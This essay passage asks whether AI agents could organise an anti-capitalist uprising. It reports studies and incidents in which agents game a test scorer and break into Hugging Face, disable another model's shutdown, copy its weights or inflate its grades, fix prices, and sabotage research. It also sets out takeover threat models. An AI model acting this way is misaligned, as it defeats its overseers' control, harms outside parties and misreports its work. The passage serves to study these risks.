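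The researchers asked for these notes, so the follow-up doesn't show that agents would choose to spread a grievance. But grievances in such notes could be hard to control, because companies are unlikely to closely read the files that agents write for one another, and filtering the files might also remove useful lessons. At the logistics firm, a complaint about unfair rejections could go unnoticed among tips on avoiding roadworks, and hundreds of dispatch agents could read it every morning.

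### The fed-up employee as a character

In the interview with Gilson, Hall says a rejected summary could affect a model's opinion of society because models have learned from a great many Reddit posts complaining about late-stage capitalism. Thankless work may lead the model to draw on those posts and adopt the persona of a "typical Reddit user" who is sceptical of American capitalism.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this kind of explanation into a general theory. To continue a story about two colleagues who secretly want the same job, a language model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. Models therefore learn to simulate a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, and what users read is mostly what the model predicts this character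 would write. On this theory, five unexplained rejections put the Assistant in a position where people in human writing are often bitter about the system, so the model makes the Assistant a little more bitter too.

Some of the evidence for the theory is comic. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In another case, someone asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and started its private reasoning with a line about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged this goal. A paperclip-making machine is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, so the model probably picked it as a fitting secret for an AI character.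 If someone coaxed a model into confessing that it planned to abolish private property, the model could be inventing a fitting secret in the same way.

Researchers have found internal patterns that become active when a model reads about secretive or sarcastic people. When they artificially strengthen one of these patterns, the Assistant becomes secretive or sarcastic too. This suggests that models use the same internal mechanisms to play the Assistant as they use to represent the people they read about.

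When *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* ran in Imas's newsletter, a reader objected that the experiment shows a model adopting a persona, not a drift in its preferences. The reader argued that human class consciousness depends on having material interests, a body and a need for income, all of which the agents lack. The researchers had already conceded much of this. They don't claim that the agents are conscious, and the newsletter version puts "preferences" in quotation marks.

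They reply that a persona can matter even if the attitudes behind it aren't genuine. An agent that decides insurance claims or shortlists job applicants has some discretion, and might use it differently while playing a resentful worker. They also suggest that such an agent might shirk or sabotage its work, but they measured only what the agents wrote. In June 2026, Hall told Gilson that he still wanted to connect the attitudes to behaviour, for example by checking whether a more Marxist agent would summarise the news differently. No independent team appears to have published a replication. In separate tests, Anthropic found that models sometimes covertly sabotage AI research when they object to the experiment, so stated objections can accompany harmful acts. It is unknown whether having five summaries rejected would be enough to prompt such sabotage.

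The agents may also have guessed what the study was about. Hall and his colleagues saw clear signs in some of the text that models knew they were being studied. Free Systems notes that Anthropic's tools detected suspicion of a test in about 29% of evaluation transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. A survey about unions that follows a string of absurd rejections is easy to recognise as an experiment on working conditions, and a model trained to be helpful might give the answers that seem expected. It might also become more guarded, so the bias could go either way.

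### Can conversation radicalise a model?

If unexplained rejections can push a persona slightly, an agent that tries to push it may do more. Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of agents in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*. One agent played a human character based on a respondent to the 2024 General Social Survey, an American opinion survey. The other had instructions to make the first agent's beliefs more extreme over a 30-turn conversation. The researchers built 3,309 characters and, every five turns, asked the character how much a belief mattered to it, how it felt about people who disagreed, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would accept violence or go to war for the belief.

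In one condition, the second agent promoted a belief that the character considered unimportant, such as the belief that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. The character became more committed on every measure, including its willingness to go to war, than it did in a neutral discussion of the same topic. The effects were larger when the second agent promoted a belief the character already held dear. Flattery, emotional appeals and criticism of opponents all worked, though no tactic was best on every measure.

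The model's readiness to fight for mountains over beaches suggests that it was matching the tone of an increasingly heated conversation. Seckin and colleagues also asked about two other beliefs to test whether the model was simply raising all its numbers. Its numbers for a related belief rose along with those for the main one, while its numbers for an unimportant belief stayed low. This makes a general rise less likely, but it fits the persona explanation well, since a model playing a zealot would be zealous about related matters too.

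The experiment used one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to play both human roles, so it can't show how a leading model would respond while working as an assistant. The researchers also told the second agent to radicalise someone, so it didn't decide to do so on its own. If a real agitator had given that instruction, it would be a case of a person using AI as a tool.

### The manifestos on Moltbook

In late January 2026, a social network called Moltbook opened to AI agents only, and the agents seemed to be radicalising one another without any researcher's help. They debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion about lobsters called Crustafarianism and posted manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI progress moves beyond human control.

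But people could take part too. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers at Wiz found the site's database unprotected. The database showed that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the claimed 1.5 million agents. The news outlet 404 Media found that the same flaw let anyone post as any agent.

Li, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to use timing to separate the agents' own posts from those that people had prompted. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes each agent at regular intervals, at least four hours apart on Moltbook, to read the site and decide whether to post. A person can tell an agent to post at any moment, which disrupts this regular timing. For each agent, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap.

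Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours between posts. The average gap is 4 hours and the coefficient of variation is about 0.16. Another agent leaves gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 12, 1 and 6 hours. Its average is also 4 hours, but its coefficient is about 1.1. Li treated agents below 0.5, like the first, as autonomous and those above 1.0, like the second, as under human influence.

Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous and 54.8% as under human influence, while the rest fell in between. Li then traced six viral themes, including consciousness, the lobster religion and hostility to humans, to the first agent to post about each. None of these agents was clearly autonomous. The first anti-human post came from an agent with a coefficient of 0.88, in the ambiguous range. Li nevertheless thinks people were behind the theme, because its share of posts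 fell from 0.43% to 0.06% after a shutdown that forced owners to log their agents back in.

Li found 118 identical posts on Moltbook reading "Karma for Karma - AI Agents United - No more humans". The posters were asking for votes ("karma" means the site's approval points), though the slogan sounds like a call for an uprising. All the posts came from agents with very irregular timing, and Li classes them as spam.

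### How far to trust the timing method

The method's main weakness is that Li could not check the classifications directly, because nobody knows which posts people prompted. An agent that wakes on schedule but posts only some of the time will look irregular without any human involvement. A person could also prompt an agent every four hours, which would make its posts look regular. The method excludes the 82% of agents that posted fewer than five times, and it couldn't classify the first poster for two of the six themes.

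Li therefore relies mainly on the shutdown to validate the method, but the account of the shutdown is inconsistent. Li says in one passage that agents under human influence returned first, making up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, but says in another that autonomous agents resumed before the human operators did. Li also calls it a 44-hour shutdown but dates it from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is about 68 hours. These problems don't prove that the classifications are wrong, but they are a reason to doubt that the 15.3% figure is accurate to a tenth of a percentage point.

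Even a perfect measure of timing wouldn't show whose ideas an agent was posting. Each owner gives an agent a file describing its personality, and Moltbook suggested topics, including discussions of AI life. An agent told to play a misanthrope could post a manifesto every four hours without further prompting. It would be classified as autonomous under Li's method, even though its hostility came from its owner.

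A simpler count supports the view that revolt was rare on the site. *Agents in the Wild*, a poster by Zhang, Mei and colleagues at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, reports 13,644 pro-human posts and 646 anti-human ones among about 137,000, a ratio of 21 to 1. The anti-human posts were often satirical. The poster doesn't explain how the researchers classified the posts, and satire is hard to classify, but the anti-human share of 0.47% is close to Li's figure for the days before the shutdown.

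Zhang and colleagues say the agents developed the lobster religion spontaneously, while Li traces it to an agent with irregular timing and thinks the founding post reads like human comedy. Neither study offers much evidence that the agents opposed capitalism. Hostility to humans doesn't imply hostility to private property, and many of the agents, or their owners, were trying to sell something. By Li's count, promotional posts rose from 20% to 28% of the total after the shutdown.

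### Do models have stable preferences?

So far the evidence suggests that a model's political statements depend heavily on its surroundings. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) challenge this picture in *Utility Engineering*. They presented models with pairs of outcomes, asked which they would prefer, and checked whether the choices fitted a single scale of value. In their statistical model, each outcome *x* has an average value μ(*x*) and some random variation with standard deviation σ(*x*), and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

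*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²))

Here Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If *x* is worth 1 more than *y* on average and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 92% of the time. Random answers would fit such a scale badly because they would often be circular, with *x* chosen over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*.

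Larger models' preferences fitted the scale better and were less often circular. Some preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that lives in some countries were worth several times as much as lives in others. The models' policy choices also tended to be left of centre. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in models as they grow, and that developers should study and control them.

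In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) dispute how much such tests reveal. They found that models' expressed preferences changed substantially with the format of the question. A forced choice can also create the appearance of a preference. Someone who values two lives equally but has to pick one may slightly favor the first one listed, or the one from the more familiar country. When the researchers added a neutral option to the comparison of lives, most of the model's apparent preference disappeared.

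Both findings may be right. If later training refines a single Assistant character, that character could answer the same kind of question consistently and still change when the context suggests another role. Free Systems describes a similar case. Models refused to "p-hack", which means trying analyses until one gives an impressive result, when researchers asked for it by name, but complied at once when the researchers presented the same request as legitimate exploration. A survey of those models' views on scientific honesty would have recorded a firm principle that the models didn't consistently follow.

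### From a stated view to a goal of its own

If an AI system's aim changes with the wording of a question, it isn't a goal of the system's own. Overwork alone can't give the system a lasting goal either, because ordinary use doesn't change the weights. A grievance would have to be passed on some other way, such as through notes. If an overworked agent leaves none, the next copy is exactly the same as one that never did any work.

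Notes can preserve a view for as long as agents keep reading them. If every dispatch agent reads a file of complaints about arbitrary managers each morning and adds its own in the evening, the view could persist for months and spread to different tasks. It might then begin to function like a goal, though a weakly held one, since the firm could end it by deleting the file.

Training could entrench this attitude. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models began to express a wish to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. They theorize that training makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would behave as the training examples show. If a developer trained its next model on records of agents at work, including those in which the agents sound bitter, it could unintentionally make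 the Assistant more like a fed-up employee. Changing the training prompts is a partial remedy. When the researchers' prompts openly asked for insecure code, the same examples no longer produced the wider hostility, because writing bad code on request isn't a sign of malice.

A goal might also develop outside any persona. Marks and colleagues don't know whether the Assistant accounts for all of a model's purposeful behaviour. One view is that the underlying model only simulates the character, and another is that it has aims of its own and plays the character to serve them. A reader of *The persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong thought it especially important to ask what more reinforcement learning will do, since it may make models less like any character in their training text. There would be no particular reason to expect an aim that came from such training to sound Marxist.

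To find out whether a view has become a goal, researchers should check whether agents act on it against their instructions. The logistics firm could tell its dispatch agents to hire the cheapest reliable haulier, then offer them a shareholder-owned company and a drivers' cooperative that charges 5% more. An agent that only talks like an anti-capitalist Reddit user will book the cheaper company. If the agents keep paying extra for the cooperative when nobody has mentioned politics, and still do so after the firm deletes their notes, the preference is probably in the model's weights.

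## Have AI agents acted together against the people in charge?

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents acted together against their instructions. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software when the agents found a way to contact one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls this the first known case of a collective of automated agents attacking without authorisation. It is also the closest thing so far to an uprising by AI agents.

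### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to obtain a secret string, the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, and let some run for days. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents went on to discuss with one another.

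On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a request for ideas in a software store that the other agents could reach. Others found it and replied. The fullest account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it.

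They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running without its usual cybersecurity filters.

The agents organised themselves quickly. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often delegated parts of the work to others. Agents claimed jobs, asked one another to wait, and vetoed plans. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed it as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. But the coordination often failed. For example, one agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

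The people in charge were slow to understand what was happening. On 27 June, a security tool had flagged earlier activity of the same kind, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. By the time another alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters.

### What the agents wanted

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, and they could have passed by submitting them. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They spent days trying to get past this check, but OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include it, so the effort didn't improve their scores.

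The agents were interested in Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier attempts, which could show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and each agent could have more than one motive.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer, or information about it | 97 |
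| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was understanding the scorer for around 60 of them and finding solutions or records for roughly 30. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to solutions, calling the search for answers online a primary driver. Either way, the agents were trying to pass. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

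The agents acted jointly, deliberately and against the rules, but in everything they did they treated the scorer's verdict as worth having. They were much like pupils who break into the staff room to find out how an exam will be marked because they want the marks. Nothing in the published findings suggests that the agents cared who ran OpenAI or owned its computers, as rebels would.

The classification is rough. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did the sorting, and the investigators had no time to check the results in detail. They also warn that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Even so, the agents being classified wrote very openly in their reasoning about cheating and deceiving the scorer, so they probably would have mentioned political motives if they had any.

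A better reason for concern is that two-thirds of the sampled agents sought infrastructure or login details that might be useful later. Omohundro predicted this behavior, and no researcher had set up the situation to produce it. But it may also have been a habit learned in training. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes earned training rewards by probing systems they weren't supposed to touch, and that such probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model.

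### Sacrifice for the collective

A strike is hard to organise because each worker would prefer to stay at work while the others take the risk. The agents had a similar problem because, to learn how the scorer worked, some of them had to run experiments that could ruin their own attempts and would help only agents still running afterwards. Many volunteered to do so. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent with a very large budget of work left, which worried that ending its run early would throw away its chance. It concluded "Sacrifice rational" after others urged it to go ahead.

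Agents that made such sacrifices for a test score might still be hard to recruit for a revolt, because they often gave up less than it seems. That agent had already seen its flag in a way it thought would disqualify it, so it believed it had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents in that position or ones that had nearly used up their budgets. The agent that invented one of these experiments prepared to run it, then decided the risk to its own task was too high and deleted its work.

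OpenAI thinks its agents helped others that asked because they had been trained to cooperate. It trains its models to work together through an official tool when several agents share a task, and it thinks this habit spread to agents with separate tasks. Some of those agents had already improvised ways to communicate during training and been rewarded for the results.

The agents were much less helpful to the humans. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a person, and none of those agents did. One reasoned that reporting exposed passwords wasn't its task.

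So if a few of the logistics firm's dispatch agents began planning to halt the lorries, the firm could not assume that the others would warn it. However, the firm would be using a finished product with its safeguards switched on. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents given the instructions and software from its coding product compromised outside systems less than a hundredth as often as agents without them. OpenAI has an interest in that result, and the experiments don't show what a thousand such agents would do if they found a message board.

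### Protecting another AI from shutdown

People had given the Hugging Face agents their goal. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues looked for a goal that nobody had assigned. They tested whether a model would resist another model's shutdown, rather than its own as in earlier tests.

The researchers placed a model in a fictional company and asked it to do a job that, if done faithfully, would lead to another AI agent's shutdown. In one version, the job was to grade the agent's answers, and the model knew that the company would retire any agent below a certain score. In another, the job was to clear files from a server that held the agent's weights. The model learned how well the two had worked together in the past, but nobody told it to protect the agent.

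All eight models tested protected the other agent to some degree. They inflated its marks, switched off the shutdown mechanism, copied its weights to another server, or graded honestly only when they thought someone was watching. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) covers an earlier version of the study with seven models. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of an agent it had worked well with. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other agent's weights in up to 97% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown 31% of the time when another agent was present, and 1% of the time when alone.

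Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly. It refused the task, called the shutdown unethical and said the other agent deserved an appeal. A union representative might say the same for a member facing dismissal, and people understandably read these results as machines taking each other's side. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) considers how such behaviour could distort a system of several models that analyses political debate. It lists "model-identity solidarity" among the risks and proposes hiding the models' identities from one another.

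### Would they do it for a human?

If the models were loyal to other AIs, they should do less for a human in the same position. The original experiments couldn't test this, because every colleague in them was an AI.

A separate team repeated the experiments with five of the models and then made that comparison. In most scenarios, the models again gave more protection to colleagues with a good record. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the published figures, but Gemini 3 Flash's differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues told the team that they had also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash without changing anything, perhaps because Google had updated the model. The 99.7% figure is therefore best read as a result for one version of the model in one set-up.

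For the comparison, the team replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and kept the record of past cooperation the same. The four models tested showed no significant difference in how much they protected the human and the AI. Their reports described the employee as a person in at least 99.8% of runs, so the models had registered the change.

These models were about as willing to cheat their employer for a person as for a program. That counts strongly against machine solidarity as the main explanation, because solidarity among workers means taking their side against someone else's. A simpler explanation is that models learn in training to avoid harming others and apply this too broadly, so they are reluctant to end anyone's job or existence. Kahn reports that Potter and colleagues list this among several possible explanations, along with role-play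 and a genuine motive to preserve other models. Song says the researchers don't know which is right.

Any one test could show "no significant difference" and still miss a modest preference for machines. If a model protects its colleague in about half of 50 runs, the margin of error is around 14 percentage points, and for the gap between two such groups it is around 20. The team compared AIs with humans but didn't test whether a model does more for a copy of itself than for an unrelated AI. Loyalty to copies would matter at the logistics firm, where every dispatch agent is a copy of the same model.

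Peer-preservation is still more plausible as a system's own goal than anything in the overwork experiment. It appeared in several kinds of task without anyone asking for it, and it changed what the models did as well as what they said. But it doesn't set machines against people. An agent with this tendency might quietly raise a lorry driver's performance score to save her job. She probably wouldn't object, though her employer would have good reason to.

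### Sellers that keep prices high

The best-established cases of AI systems acting together come from markets, and there the joint action makes money for the owners.

Emilio Calvano and three other economists simulated two firms in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Each firm had a simple learning program that set its price every round. The program tried out prices, kept a running estimate of the profit from each one in each situation, and came to choose those with the highest estimates. The programs couldn't send each other messages, and nobody told them to cooperate.

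The economists measured the result with a profit gain,

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π is the average profit per firm, π_N is the profit if the firms compete and π_M is the profit if they set prices as a single monopolist would. Full competition gives 0 and a perfect cartel gives 1. In the main set-up, π_N was about 0.22 and π_M about 0.34. The programs typically reached a Δ between 0.7 and 0.9, so each firm earned at least 0.30.

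The programs sustained these prices by retaliating against price cuts. When the economists forced one program to undercut its rival, the rival cut its own price in the next round, which made undercutting unprofitable. Over the following rounds, both returned to roughly their earlier prices. In Salib and Goldstein's trading game, each side likewise keeps the peace because it values future dealings, but here the programs cooperated at their customers' expense.

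These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which few real markets would allow. Language models need far fewer. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar market, with instructions to seek long-run profit and no mention of collusion. Within a few hundred rounds, their prices were well above the competitive level. Small changes in the instructions affected prices. Agents reminded that a lower price usually sells more charged less than agents told to avoid anything that would hurt profits, though both charged more than the competitive level. In their written plans, the agents often expressed concern about starting a price war.

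More recent models have colluded openly. In February 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run small businesses, described a simulated contest between vending machine operators. Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, persuaded its competitors to agree on prices. It also directed them to expensive suppliers and kept the cheap ones to itself, so it cooperated only when that was profitable.

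If the dispatch agents of two haulage firms coordinated to keep prices high, shops across the region would pay more for deliveries, and the firms might be breaking competition law. The agents would be defying regulators, but they would be serving their owners at the public's expense. Businesses fixed prices long before AI. Adam Smith complained in 1776 that people of the same trade rarely meet without ending in a conspiracy against the public.

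### Joint action without a political aim

Joint action, one of the three things a successful uprising would require, has been hard to call far-fetched since July 2026. Hundreds of agents shared work for days, across separate tasks and against explicit restrictions, while the company running them failed to recognise what it was seeing. The claim that machines could never organise an uprising is therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss one.

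Nobody has shown a group of AI agents arriving at a shared political purpose by themselves. The manifestos on Moltbook are a possible exception, but people may have prompted many of them. The Hugging Face agents were trying to pass a test, and the sellers were trying to make a profit. In both cases, the agents had a common purpose because people had given them the same kind of task. The models that protected other models would have protected a human about as much.

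This is less reassuring than it sounds, because agents can pick up goals from each other. OpenAI lists this among the four causes of the July incident. It describes an agent that recognised it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and gave it six minutes. The agents had no reliable way to tell who was posting until some of them began signing their messages on 13 July, and even then at least one acted on a signature without checking it. A person with a political cause who got into such a channel might be able to direct 700 agents by posing as another agent handing out assignments, without persuading them of anything.

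## What would an uprising need in order to succeed?

Seven hundred agents taking orders from a stranger could do a lot of damage but would still be far from replacing capitalism. Even successful revolts usually change who governs but leave land and industry in much the same hands. Sociologists call the rare kind that changes both a social revolution. Beck's *Revolutions* quotes the American sociologist Theda Skocpol, who defines social revolutions as "rapid, basic transformations of a society's state and class structures", brought about partly by revolts from below. In *France, Russia, China* (1976), Skocpol counts only a handful of successes, the clearest being France in 1789, Russia in 1917 and China between 1911 and 1949.

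AI systems would first need a shared aim and a way to act on it together. To win, they would also need the resources to keep going, opponents too weak or divided to stop them, and a workable system to replace capitalism.

### A shared aim

Revolutionaries can win without agreeing on much. In 1789 French peasants wanted to stop paying dues to their lords, while the lawyers in the National Assembly wanted a constitution. For a time it was enough that both wanted the old arrangements gone. Skocpol doubts that any society ever chose a social revolution, and writes that societies only "backed into" them.

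People usually come to share even a vague aim through years of meetings, pamphlets and common hardship. Copies of one AI model would share an aim as soon as training produced it, so a single update could spread it to every office that used the model. The aim would also be easier to remove than one held by a social class, because a developer that noticed the problem could withdraw every copy under its control.

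Copies with the same weights can still have conflicting interests. If each dispatch agent aimed to keep itself running, the agents would compete for the same computers. Models from competing developers might have even less in common. Researchers have not yet found a stable aim of abolishing private ownership in any model, so this condition is unmet as of late 2026.

### Why people who agree may still not act

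Mancur Olson, an American economist, explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people who share an aim often fail to act on it. Suppose 1,000 drivers would each gain £10,000 if a revolt took over the depots, whether or not they joined it. Joining costs a driver £50 in expected fines and raises the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point. Her expected gain from joining is 0.001 × £10,000, or £10, so she does better to stay at home. If all 1,000 drivers reason this way, nobody revolts, although each would have paid £50 for a successful takeover.

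Economists call this the free-rider problem. It tends to be worse in large groups, where one person makes less difference. Unions reduce it by offering benefits that only members receive, such as strike pay. A revolt can also start if one participant has so much at stake that acting is worthwhile even if no one else helps.

Whether AI agents would free-ride depends on what they want. Suppose 1,000 agents all want the drivers to own the depots and don't mind which agent takes the risk. Each agent weighs a gain to all the drivers of £10,000 (0.001 × £10 million) against a cost of £50, so it joins. But an agent that wants to keep itself running is in the same position as the driver, because it gains nothing from a revolt that ends in its own deletion. The Hugging Face agents were in between. Many gave up their own attempts to help the others, though often when they thought they had little left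 to lose.

### Who moves first?

People who are willing to join a revolt may still wait for others to start. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person will. At that number, the expected benefits of joining begin to outweigh the expected harms. Rioting gets safer as the crowd grows, because each rioter is less likely to be arrested. Strikes work similarly, and Granovetter expects teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

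He imagines 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. He then replaces the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The same person breaks the window, but nobody else will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. Newspapers would probably report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

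The general rule is short. Let F(*r*) be the share of the group whose thresholds are *r* or less. If a share *r*(*t*) has joined by time *t*, then

*r*(*t* + 1) = F(*r*(*t*))

and the riot stops growing when F(*r*) = *r*.

Identical copies of a model in identical situations would all have the same threshold, which makes them an unusual crowd.

| Group of 100 | Thresholds | How many act |
|---|---|---|
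| Mixed crowd | 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | 100 |
| Mixed crowd with one person replaced | 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | 1 |
| Identical copies | All 10 | 0 |
| Identical copies, with 10 outsiders already acting | All 10 | 100, plus the outsiders |

Ten outsiders, who might be people or agents built on another model, are enough to start an uprising among 100 copies that would otherwise never act. Anyone watching the copies would see no gradual build-up beforehand.

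Real decisions are less exact than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, allow people to act before others have reached their threshold, or to hold back afterwards. If *T* is a person's threshold and *L* is the share of the group already acting, both in per cent, the probability that the person acts is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*m*(*T* − *L*)))

where a smaller *m* means more randomness. This suits language models, which usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies with the same input may act differently. Take 1,000 copies that each wait for 15% of the group, with *m* set at 0.2, one of the values that Macy and Evtushenko use. About 5% of the copies act by chance at the first step. The share then rises to about 11%, then to a third, and then to 97%. If the copies wait for 25% instead, the process stalls with about eight of them acting. Macy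 and Evtushenko call a start of this kind spontaneous instigation, and suggest that it may help explain surprises such as the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

In practice, copies seldom share one threshold, because each has different instructions, notes and messages in its context window. An agent that has just read about its own replacement might act first, while one halfway through a hospital delivery might not act at all. This variety makes an instigator more likely, but also makes it more likely that a gap between thresholds will stall the revolt. Agents also need to see what the others are doing. An agent that will act only after ten others have will never act if it can observe only three, so a firm can make a cascade much harder to start by separating and monitoring its agents' channels.

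The Hugging Face break-in showed that joint action is at least possible in late 2026. Granovetter warns that it is risky to infer what individuals are like from what a group does, and this applies to agents too. A single message might be enough to make a thousand obedient agents join a revolt, and most of the agents in a revolt that size might only be following the others.

### Electricity, chips and repairs

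An uprising that lasted more than a few days would need computers, electricity, spare parts, and someone to install them. AI systems own none of these and have no money to buy them. Engineers balance the electricity grid, crews repair its lines, and drivers deliver fuel and cooling equipment. Chips also need replacing when they fail. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. Software handled nearly all of these interruptions, but it can't replace a dead component. The supply of new chips depends heavily on two companies. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of those chips.

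Robots do little of this work so far. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), the world's factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, including over 600,000 installed that year. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. But a typical industrial robot is an arm that welds or lifts things in one place. The world average is 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for every 66 (International Federation of Robotics, 2026). South Korea, which has the highest density, has about one for every nine.

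Robots that could work in places designed for people are much rarer. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) reports that the federation, in its first count of humanoids, found about 7,000 sales for industrial and professional service use in 2025. Many did no productive work, because research institutions had bought them or companies were using them to collect data for AI models. Bank of America's researchers expect manufacturers to ship 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. Shipments would have to nearly double every year to get there, and 1.2 million humanoids would be about one for every 3,000 workers in the world.

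The risk looks greater when other kinds of robots are counted. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American research organisation, include self-driving vehicles and drones, and warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving as the bodies of hostile AI. They recommend designing robots for specialised jobs and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. An AI would only have to control these machines, not build them. But a delivery drone can't repair a substation whatever software it runs, so hijacked robots would be better at disrupting an economy than at maintaining one.

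In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer describes a RAND study he led on how AI could cause human extinction. His team asked only whether an AI could succeed, and tried to disprove their own hypothesis that it couldn't. They concluded that it would be very hard but not quite impossible. An AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the physical systems that could bring it about, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep working after there were no people left to support it.

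Extinction and an uprising are different outcomes, and some of these requirements apply to only one of them. An uprising that left people alive could rely on the engineers who already run the grid, as long as they cooperated, which new rulers can't take for granted. When the Bolsheviks seized power in 1917, staff at the ministries and the State Bank went on strike, and the new government had to wait weeks for money from the bank.

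In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation concerned with threats to human survival, replies to RAND that an AI would have no need to hurry once people had lost control, because it could have them build whatever it still lacked. This is a good reason not to count on AI's physical dependence on people as a safeguard after a takeover. Before a takeover, that dependence is still a serious obstacle, because in late 2026 AI systems rely on people for everything from generating power to replacing broken parts.

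### A state too weak to stop it

Rebels can succeed with fewer resources if the government is already collapsing. In Skocpol's account, the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions each combined three developments: the collapse of the central administration and army, widespread peasant revolts, and political movements led by marginal elites. Peasants always had grievances, so grievances can't explain the timing of the revolutions. Skocpol quotes the historian Christopher Lasch's remark that "not oppression, but weakness, breeds revolution". In 1905, strikes and rural revolts spread across Russia, but most of the army stayed loyal and the tsar kept his throne. By 1917, the army had suffered years of defeats, and soldiers in the capital joined the crowds.

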